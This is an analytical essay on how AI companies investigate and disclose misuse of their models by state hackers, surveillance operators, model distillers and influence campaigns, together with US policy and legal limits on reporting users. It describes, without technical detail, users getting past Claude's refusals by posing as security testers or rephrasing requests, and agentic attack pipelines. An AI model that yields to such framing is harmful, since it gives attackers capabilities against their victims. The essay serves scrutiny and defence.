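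Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. This is possible, but Anthropic has since reported many more Chinese users with apparent state links, and most of them seem to have chosen Claude simply because it was useful.

Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, instead of leaving some open to watch the hackers. It also brought in the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". Staff therefore had to decide which targets needed to know and how sure to be before alarming one, within the legal limits on sharing users' data.

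Anthropic's report of November 13 named China but none of the victims. A day later the company openly corrected its shorter public summary, which had given the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. The hackers' system had made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. The error had exaggerated one of the most striking facts about the case by a factor of hundreds.

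### What critics wanted to see

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, perhaps four to six times per target. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Klein thought the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

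Anthropic based the 80 to 90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which outsiders can't examine. It also seems to leave out a large piece of human work. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that gave Claude its tasks and collected the results, and people did that beforehand.

Security specialists were divided. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticized Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators and said the hackers' methods were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A consultant who posts as Kostas T summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing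 the campaign but said defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. This answers only part of the complaint, because a large security firm could look for the hackers in its clients' networks, but a hospital or a small ministry without such an agreement could not look for them in its own. One of the main arguments for leaving these decisions to companies is that their public reports reach organizations like these.

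The charge that the report was marketing is harder to settle. Anthropic did use the report to argue that defenders need Claude too. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. But LeCun worked for a competitor, and a company can have a commercial reason to publish something true. CyberScoop's article quotes nobody outside Anthropic who had seen the evidence and could confirm it.

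Anthropic's reporting has since weakened another objection from some researchers, who doubted that AI agents could carry out multi-step attacks without human input. By September 2026, the company was describing a criminal operation in which agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, spanning over 40 companies' systems, in about 34 hours.

Anthropic had also become more open by then, and published technical indicators for many of its hacking cases in 2026.

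### How hackers' use of AI has changed

The first public report of this kind, in February 2024, was much less dramatic. The five groups whose accounts OpenAI and Microsoft shut had used AI mostly for research, translation and simple coding. The Russian group, which Microsoft links to a military intelligence unit, asked about satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for experts on its country and drafted emails that could trick them. One Chinese group used the model rather like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies and prominent people. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models gave hackers only "limited, incremental" help beyond what existing tools offered.

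The attributions in that report were probably stronger than most later ones, because the investigation started with known hackers. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the company's analysts were already tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them tied to states. They told OpenAI what activity they had seen from these groups' infrastructure, and OpenAI looked for matching use of its models. Microsoft also listed other researchers' names for each group, so outsiders could compare the findings with years of earlier work. In September 2025 Anthropic had to start with suspicious accounts and work out who was behind them.

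The best attempt to measure the change since then is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic employees. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

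Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. They chose addition because they wanted a user who had built working malware to score above zero even with no known victim. The score therefore measures how worried defenders should be about a user, and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

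About two thirds of the users (560) had sought help with malware, and a similar share with disguising malicious files. Only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but their average risk score was 56, against 47 for the whole group. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The hackers behind the September 2025 campaign scored 100, although several low-risk users had tried more techniques. According to Guru and colleagues, the hackers stood out because they had built a system that let Claude chain the steps of an attack by itself.

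The rise from 33% to 56% may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They chose accounts they had enough detail about, so the sample may not represent everyone who misuses Claude for hacking, let alone hackers who use other models. They devised the score themselves, and it counts the model's contribution and the impact, so part of the link between working inside a victim's network and a high score may come from how the score is defined. They don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned by mistake. The study is good evidence of what the banned users wanted help with, but weaker evidence of how fast the danger is growing.

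The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, fit the same trend. One Russian-speaking user was part of an operation that spied on more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and military. The group set up AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it. It stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so it could reach guests with ties to Ukraine.

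A second group, in the Chinese city of Changsha, had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One of the group's workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic called the group's work espionage but did not say the group worked for the state. The group used AI to scout foreign governments, but all the victims of the attacks it carried out by hand were in China.

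### Surveillance and weapons

Surveillance cases show how much a company can learn about a government from one customer. Anthropic found a user, probably a consultant in Bamako, who had relied on Claude as the main engineer of a system for Mali's intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the user's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a report on any phone number. An outside investigator might have learned that the system existed, but probably not who had asked for that change.

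Several other cases concerned China. One user searched messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people in Syria who might inform on fighters from the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from western China. The user didn't know Arabic, so Claude drafted messages to the potential informants in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they came in. Anthropic also found accounts that it linked to Chinese police and state security offices. One account had Claude recommend 10 private citizens for "control", which can mean anything from monitoring to coercive questioning. Another asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

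Anthropic openly reported its own failures in these cases. Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest but complied when the user rephrased the request. In another case, it helped over many sessions and nothing stopped it. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these failures out.

Some findings are of direct military interest. One user, whom Anthropic connected to Iran, compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces from public information, and the company passed its findings to government authorities. A Chinese user built software for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In northern Yemen, a group developing guided weapons test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. An intelligence agency would normally have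 to work hard to learn so quickly that a test had failed and what the engineers thought had caused it.

### Chinese companies that copied Claude

The same report accuses seven Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the companies reached it through networks of fraudulent accounts. The totals in the table cover different periods, so they are not a ranking.

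| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two companies are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic states high confidence in its attributions, but the strength of its evidence varies. It can count requests to Claude but usually can't observe training, which takes place on another company's computers. For SenseTime it had close to direct evidence, because SenseTime used Claude to write the distillation software and to run and monitor the training. The evidence against MiniMax is more circumstantial. Anthropic found that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a service selling access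 only to American models, and inferred that MiniMax did this to collect users' conversations for training.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models'. As a result, Anthropic received material from people who did not know they were dealing with an American company. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military buildings. Another request exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

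An intelligence agency that obtained such material would presumably classify it. At Anthropic, it arrived in the company's ordinary records. The investigators didn't need a clearance to read it, and the company could decide how much to publish. This may be the clearest case of uncleared staff holding foreign intelligence that their own government would want.

Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since it is accusing its competitors of taking its product. It has some outside support from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, which in the same week accused Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort to distil American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them, which would make their advisory less independent than it looks.

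Google was more cautious in February, when its *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) attributed attempts to copy its models to "private sector entities all over the world". One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning of Gemini, Google's model, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Google and Anthropic may have faced different attackers, so their accounts don't contradict each other.

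### How sure the investigators are

Anthropic states more confidence in some cases than in others, which is a good sign, because a company that wanted only headlines would have claimed high confidence in all of them.

| Case | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Stated confidence | Main grounds it has given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against about thirty organisations, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | High | Overlap with known hackers, choice of targets, working hours |
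| Spying on Ukraine and Europe | Hackers with links to the Russian state | None stated | Language, methods, targets, consistency with public reporting |
| Recruiting informants in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low | Language, match with state priorities |
| Monitoring of Chinese dissidents and foreign media | A contractor for Chinese government clients | Medium | Briefings written for officials, recommendations only a state could carry out |
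| Two Iranian surveillance units | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies | High | Tasks from senior officials, a shared case-management system |

Still, readers can't tell how much evidence Anthropic needs to move from medium to high confidence. In its full report on the 2025 campaign, the company stated Chinese sponsorship as fact, without giving a confidence level or any of Klein's reasons. It used the words "high confidence" only in the shorter summary.

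AI companies can draw on what users say about themselves, evidence that Mandiant rarely had. In a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders, one user told Claude they were an information security officer for the state. People seem less guarded with a chatbot than with a stranger. But they also lie to it, as the hackers who posed as security testers did. A user writing a proposal for the Chinese navy claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence industry.

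Investigators also used to take a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that this is no longer reliable, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. Investigators must therefore rely more on infrastructure and choice of targets, which a careful attacker can fake. The change doesn't affect Klein's reasons for blaming China the year before, since none of them depended on the hackers' skill.

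Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer. Stolen keys make it even harder to tell who is using the model. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed his requests with those of the rightful owners. An investigator who looked only at the account could have blamed the key's owner.

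Clearances might help with attribution, because an agency may already know who uses a particular server. But a cleared investigator couldn't publish that information without permission, so her readers could check even less. It would help them more if companies gave their grounds for every attribution and their level of confidence in it.

### What Google and Microsoft can see

Google has a wider view than Anthropic because it bought Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at victims' request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations, records from Gemini, and Google's own research. An analyst with access to all three might see a hacker plan an attack with Gemini and then find traces of it in a victim's network. Anthropic normally sees what a hacker does with Claude and depends on others to learn what happened outside it.

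This wider view lets Google report on hackers' use of AI even when they don't use Google's products. In early November 2025, a week before Anthropic's report on the Chinese campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced that hackers were using malware that calls on AI to change its own behaviour while it runs. In May 2026 Google said it had found the first attack code it believed someone had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw. The attacker was planning to use the code widely, and Google thought its discovery might have prevented that. Google was cautious about AI's role because finished code doesn't necessarily reveal who or what wrote it, whereas Anthropic can watch Claude write the code.

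Google's reports also provide some independent support for Anthropic's main conclusion. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarised a Google report from the same month as Anthropic's, which found that criminals and state hackers were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. Both companies sell AI, and Google also sells threat intelligence, so they share some incentives to warn about these attacks, but they reached similar conclusions from largely separate data.

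Microsoft has a similar advantage because it can follow hackers through its customers' systems. In July 2026 it described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic later reported. Anthropic added how the hackers had used AI, and Microsoft's earlier account made it much less likely that Anthropic had misread its logs.

In 2024 Microsoft also promised to tell other AI providers when it saw a known hacker using their services, and to share enough data for them to verify the finding. This is probably the best check on company investigators so far. A second company can use its own records to confirm or reject an accusation before anyone publishes it, and neither company's staff need a clearance, but this works only when both companies have seen the same people.

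### What stays hidden

Each company sees only part of what a hacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described an apparent surveillance operation, seemingly from China, whose operators appeared to have used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American lab. Neither company could have reconstructed the whole operation from its own records. Anthropic has also found users who switch to another company's model when Claude refuses, so a refusal that looks like a success in Anthropic's logs may only have sent the user to another model.

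Users can also hide from investigators by disguising their location, buying access from resellers that mix many customers' requests together, or rotating through throwaway accounts. Anthropic also reports abuse of arrangements under which it doesn't keep a customer's conversations. These arrangements protect the privacy of legitimate businesses but leave investigators with little to read.

Nobody can tell from published cases how common such misuse is. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical. In a rare broader account, it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody outside the company can say how many others it missed or how many harmless researchers lost their accounts.

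The largest gap in what company investigators can see is the use of models that people run on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without a company keeping a record. The Malian surveillance system already ran on local models when Anthropic banned the consultant who had built it, so the ban stopped his work with Claude but not the surveillance. The Chinese user who simulated attacks on Taiwan had connected his software to a model on an internal network. An intelligence agency that has broken into such a network may be able to see how the model is used, but a company investigator can't, and without a clearance she may never learn that the people she banned have continued their work.

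## Whether exposing state influence operations works

A ban ends a user's access to only one company's models. When the user is running an influence operation, a deceptive campaign to shift opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it, companies hope that exposing it publicly will do more. A fake grassroots movement ought to lose much of its value once people know who runs it, whereas a hacker can still use stolen files after being named. In practice, exposure has helped other companies remove accounts and has warned some of the people being used. It has been less effective at stopping determined governments, and many of the exposed operations had so few readers that there was little influence to undo.

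### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. It could learn this only because the user's account was still open.

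Investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found a small number of posts using it on X, Blogspot, YouTube and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. The YouTube videos each had fewer than ten views, most of the posts on X had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

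Other status reports described a much larger effort called "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams elsewhere. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts got more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI couldn't confirm most of these claims. Officials reporting on their own work have reason to exaggerate it, but they are unlikely to invent such poor results.

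Much of this work was harassment, and audience size is a bad measure of whether harassment works. If a threat frightens one person into no longer speaking in public, the police have succeeded, even if nobody else saw it. Operators spread a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. According to the user, others posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident and forged documents from an American county court to get an account taken down.

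### How the Breakout Scale works

AI companies usually rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message travels from where the operators put it. Ben Nimmo, who now works on OpenAI's misuse investigation team, published the scale at Brookings in 2020.

| Category | How far the message has spread |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or several platforms without breaking out on any |
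| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

OpenAI did not rate the Takaichi campaign, but its findings are detailed enough to place it in Category Two. The hashtag appeared on four platforms, which rules out Category One. To reach Category Three, the posts would have needed to spread among real users outside the operation, and the tiny view counts suggest that they didn't. OpenAI also reported no news coverage, celebrity support or official reaction.

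The rating is provisional because the deleted accounts may have done better than the ones that survived. The operators also claimed to have asked Japanese influencers for support, and the campaign would have been rated Five if a famous one had agreed.

The scale can produce odd rankings. In February 2026 OpenAI gave a low Four to an operation defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The operation's Facebook posts typically got single-digit engagement, but regional news sites had apparently published some of its articles. OpenAI gave the same rating to an operation that placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist. It gave only a high Three to accounts that supplied content to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, because no mainstream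 outlet had picked up the content.

The Breakout Scale therefore measures little about how many people read something, and it doesn't measure whether they believed it. A single figure for reach can also mislead, as the Rybar case shows. One of the operation's users generated seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The operation's reach therefore depended mainly on who posted the text.

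Companies also get ratings wrong. In 2024 OpenAI gave Category Three to a Russian operation called Stop News, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI acknowledged that later research by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and by independent researchers indicated that the operators had probably made up these partnerships.

### Fake institutes and fake journalists

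The earliest cases were mostly crude. *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, from Dark Reading in May 2024, reported that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed rated above Two on the Breakout Scale. By 2026, some operators were putting more work into making fake institutions look real.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. Users in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting it on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The institute's website offered a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, and listed experts including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

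The posts drew few views, but about a dozen related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three. It was very confident that the accounts originated in Russia but did not name an agency. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but couldn't tell how they were connected to the operators.

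In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two more successful campaigns. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", ran a research organisation in Latin America under a fictitious leader, Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for. The operators also spread false stories to discredit Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government had to deny.

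Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI cited fact-checks and official denials in rating Dark Clark a Five. The rating involves some interpretation, because a denial isn't amplification by a celebrity. But a rumour about the water supply has clearly reached the public if a government feels obliged to answer it.

The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but the articles often attracted little reaction. OpenAI rated the campaign a Four. It thought the operators behaved like a firm for hire, but did not identify them.

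### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic described nine influence cases in September 2026. Several involved private firms or political groups, which may or may not have been working for a state.

| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks ran it | Size or channels | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Local coordinator for Politology, a Russian influence organisation | Daily broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets | Four |
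| Propaganda for audiences in Iran and abroad | People at three Iranian state institutions | Paid promotion on over 100 channels | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League | One person, with no proven link to the party | At least 300 invented stories | Three |
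| News sites slanted for paying clients | A French advertising agency | About 70 sites and 8,900 articles | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Two |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | People linked to the exiled opposition group MEK | The group's own media and social accounts | Two |
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | An unidentified Kenyan operator | Batches of 50 posts | One |
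| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Four people supplying Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Established state outlets | None given |

The ratings aren't entirely consistent. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. It gave the Malaysian operation a Two because it was on several platforms but hadn't reached a wider audience. A difference of one category between two cases is best treated as a matter of opinion.

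Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest real audiences came through state media such as radio and global television. Banning Claude users doesn't stop those broadcasts. Anthropic could, however, stop the MEK operation from using Claude for live conversations in the name of a real activist, whose contacts apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. That was probably more useful than removing another source of posts that few people read.

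The Emirati case supports leaving publication to companies. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the user was linked to Emirati officials. The user had ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, to be delivered by people who would seem independent. The UAE is a close US partner, and a US agency with the same evidence might well have kept quiet to protect the relationship.

### What operators do after exposure

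Some influence operations continue openly after being exposed. Brandt observed in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the Burke Institute's website was still live and adding material the week after OpenAI exposed it. The institute issued an angry statement disputing press coverage but didn't address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

Others return to the same company or try another. OpenAI exposed Stop News in October 2024 and encountered it again in 2025, when Stop News's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about a banned user who had come back. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. China's "cyber special operations" reportedly ran models on their own computers, where no American company could ban them.

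Earlier exposure hadn't ended the Chinese effort either. Meta publicly linked the network known as Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement in August 2023, and OpenAI exposed one of its websites in May 2024, but the police user was still reporting on related work in late 2025. One X account that had insulted a dissident in January 2025 was attacking Takaichi that November.

These cases don't show how often exposure fails, because investigators notice operators who return but have nothing to find when operators give up or lose their funding. The companies' reports also don't compare exposed operations with similar ones left alone, which would be the best way to measure the effect.

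The benefits to other companies are easier to establish. After reviewing OpenAI's information on the Burke Institute, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. It also found that the operators had tried to put papers by invented authors on real academic sites, according to Brandt. Neither company would have seen all of this alone. Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's October report, covering different parts of the world, both pointed to Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence arm. This gives researchers a lead, though OpenAI did not blame the organisation.

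Exposure can also help people whose names or work the operators have used. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers listed by the Burke Institute said the affiliation was false. The employees of Dark Clark's research centre can now find out who was behind it. Exposure helped readers of the invented Iranian journalists less, because OpenAI did not name any of the outlets that had published them. It could have told the editors privately, given them a chance to correct the record, and then published the outlets' names.

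Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, wants AI companies to publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies came to do. A regular schedule would make it harder for a company to hold back an embarrassing case or rush out a convenient one.

### Whether covert persuasion changes minds

Companies can count views and followers, but they can't see whether a post changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who saw the post with similar people who didn't.

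Most of the operations above probably changed few minds, because hardly anyone saw the posts and a stranger's comment under a news story is easy to ignore. That weakens the case for treating every batch of fake comments as a national security emergency. Investigators should probably worry more about operations that hold people's attention long enough to make an argument, such as the one linked to the MEK. Anthropic reported that the operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from their conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

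A false message can do harm without changing anyone's politics. People who hear during a protest that their water is about to be cut off may act on the rumour within hours. Many small shifts in opinion could also matter in a close election if an operation reached enough voters, but few of these operations did.

### When the company has a stake

AI companies need data centres, and many Americans don't want to live near one. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One group posed as Americans and posted comments and cartoons on X about data centres raising electricity bills. OpenAI thought the group's operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

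The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, but couldn't establish which institution the operators belonged to. It rated this activity Category One and found that neither campaign had gained much genuine engagement.

The report came out during a political fight over data centres. That day, Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate Chinese manipulation of public opinion. House Republicans had already written to the White House and the FBI about foreign campaigns against data centres, and developer Kevin O'Leary had blamed foreign influence for opposition to his Utah project, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI was echoing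 others in the industry.

Independent evidence gives this story little support. Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, had followed the opposition for a year and told WIRED that Americans were leading it. The main exceptions it found were a network with AI-generated avatars that sporadically mentioned American technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money. The complaint about bills also has a real basis. TechSpot objected to OpenAI's statement that the accounts "claimed" prices were rising, because Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267% near data centres. TechSpot also cited a survey in which 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near their home, up from 42% nine months earlier.

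OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It called the debate legitimate, wrote that the campaigns were exploiting existing concerns, and admitted that they had not spread widely. A company trying to discredit its critics would be unlikely to stress how little attention the campaigns received. According to a summary of an event held by OpenAI, its investigators have said that they look for deception and hidden coordination and don't try to suppress political argument. The threat also has a precedent, since the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant had earlier identified Chinese-origin campaigns against Western companies in rare earths, another industry that Beijing considers strategic. OpenAI would have deserved criticism if it had found such accounts and hidden them because the subject was awkward.

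The findings are probably accurate, but the emphasis is harder to defend. In February OpenAI put two operations with low Four ratings into a general report, alongside romance scams. In June it gave a whole report to campaigns that almost nobody had seen, and called them significant. Outsiders can't know whether it would have done the same for equally weak accounts that praised data centres. It would be better to give the evidence to an independent group such as Graphika and let that group decide how much attention the case deserved. Other AI companies could check the data, but they have the same interest in the outcome because they also need data centres.

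### What the government stopped doing

In 2025 the US government closed or cut back four of its main efforts against foreign influence. On February 5, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with social media companies. She wanted to free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "weaponization" and of prosecutors abusing their discretion.

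The same month, the Department of Homeland Security put on leave CISA staff who had worked on election disinformation. It soon ended funding for a centre that passed threat information to election offices. Before becoming the department's secretary, Kristi Noem had told senators that CISA had strayed far from its mission by getting involved in misinformation.

In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. He accused it and its predecessor, the Global Engagement Center, of spending more than $50 million a year to silence Americans. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she was winding down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had once directed. She called it redundant, moved its core functions elsewhere in her office, and said the previous administration had used it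 to justify suppressing free speech.

The complaint about free speech deserves to be taken seriously, because federal officials had contacted platforms about Americans' posts, and a platform may find it hard to refuse an agency that can investigate it. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned an injunction against such contacts because the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek it, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. But the administration could have forbidden agencies to ask platforms to remove Americans' posts and kept the warnings about foreign accounts.

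In 2024, CISA ran a war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours. It would be largely absent from the 2026 midterm elections, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes CNN reporting that intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but that cuts had hobbled their ability to tell election officials about them. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports weaker cooperation with industry.

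In a televised address in July 2026, President Trump warned that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 vote, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*. His administration had already cut thousands of workers whose jobs included keeping elections secure, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*.

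Companies can fill only part of the gap. Tisler (2026) writes in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* that their threat reports and those of independent monitors offer "a glimpse" of how foreign tactics are changing. But a company can't bring charges or impose sanctions, and it tends to publish too late to help during a vote. OpenAI, for example, didn't publish its account of the October 2025 campaign against Takaichi until February 2026. A local official who hears a fake recording about closed polling stations on election day needs an answer within the hour from someone voters will believe.

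The cuts also weaken the argument for giving company investigators security clearances. A clearance achieves little if nobody at an agency has the job of contacting the investigator, and the government has closed or shrunk the offices most likely to do so about election influence.

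## Whom companies may tell about their users, and when

US law limits what a company can tell the government about a user. Threats to someone's life are legally the easiest to report, hackers are fairly easy, and propagandists are the hardest. The law rarely requires companies to report anything other than child sexual abuse material and the incidents covered by newer AI laws, so each company otherwise decides for itself when to report.

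### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, with email and early data storage in mind. It restricts companies that let the public send messages or that store or process data for the public. These companies generally can't disclose the contents of a customer's communications to anyone. They can give other records, such as names and login times, to private parties but not to US government bodies. Officials who want the contents usually need a warrant, and a user can sue a company that wrongly discloses them.

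The act has several exceptions. A company can disclose contents with the consent of the sender or the recipient, or where it must do so to protect its own rights or property, which may cover some reports about hackers who abuse its service. It can also disclose them to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". This exception permits disclosure even if the belief turns out to be wrong, but doesn't require it.

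The emergency exception has a gap for companies with users abroad. It covers disclosures to a "governmental entity", which the act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. Read literally, the exception lets a company send a frightening conversation to the FBI, which can warn a foreign police force, but not to the foreign police directly.

The act's coverage of chatbots is unsettled. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI, which as the recipient would be free to share the message. In the 2000s, federal courts held that an airline or an online shop doesn't become a communications provider just because customers use its website. But a person who uploads documents for a model to analyse looks much like a customer of a data-processing service. The act protects that customer's data only if the company has no right to look at it for other purposes,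 and AI companies commonly reserve the right to review conversations for safety or use them for training. Business customers whose contracts forbid this have a stronger claim to protection.

A cautious company lawyer will probably assume the act applies. If it doesn't, the privacy of a conversation depends largely on the company's policy, which the company can change.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

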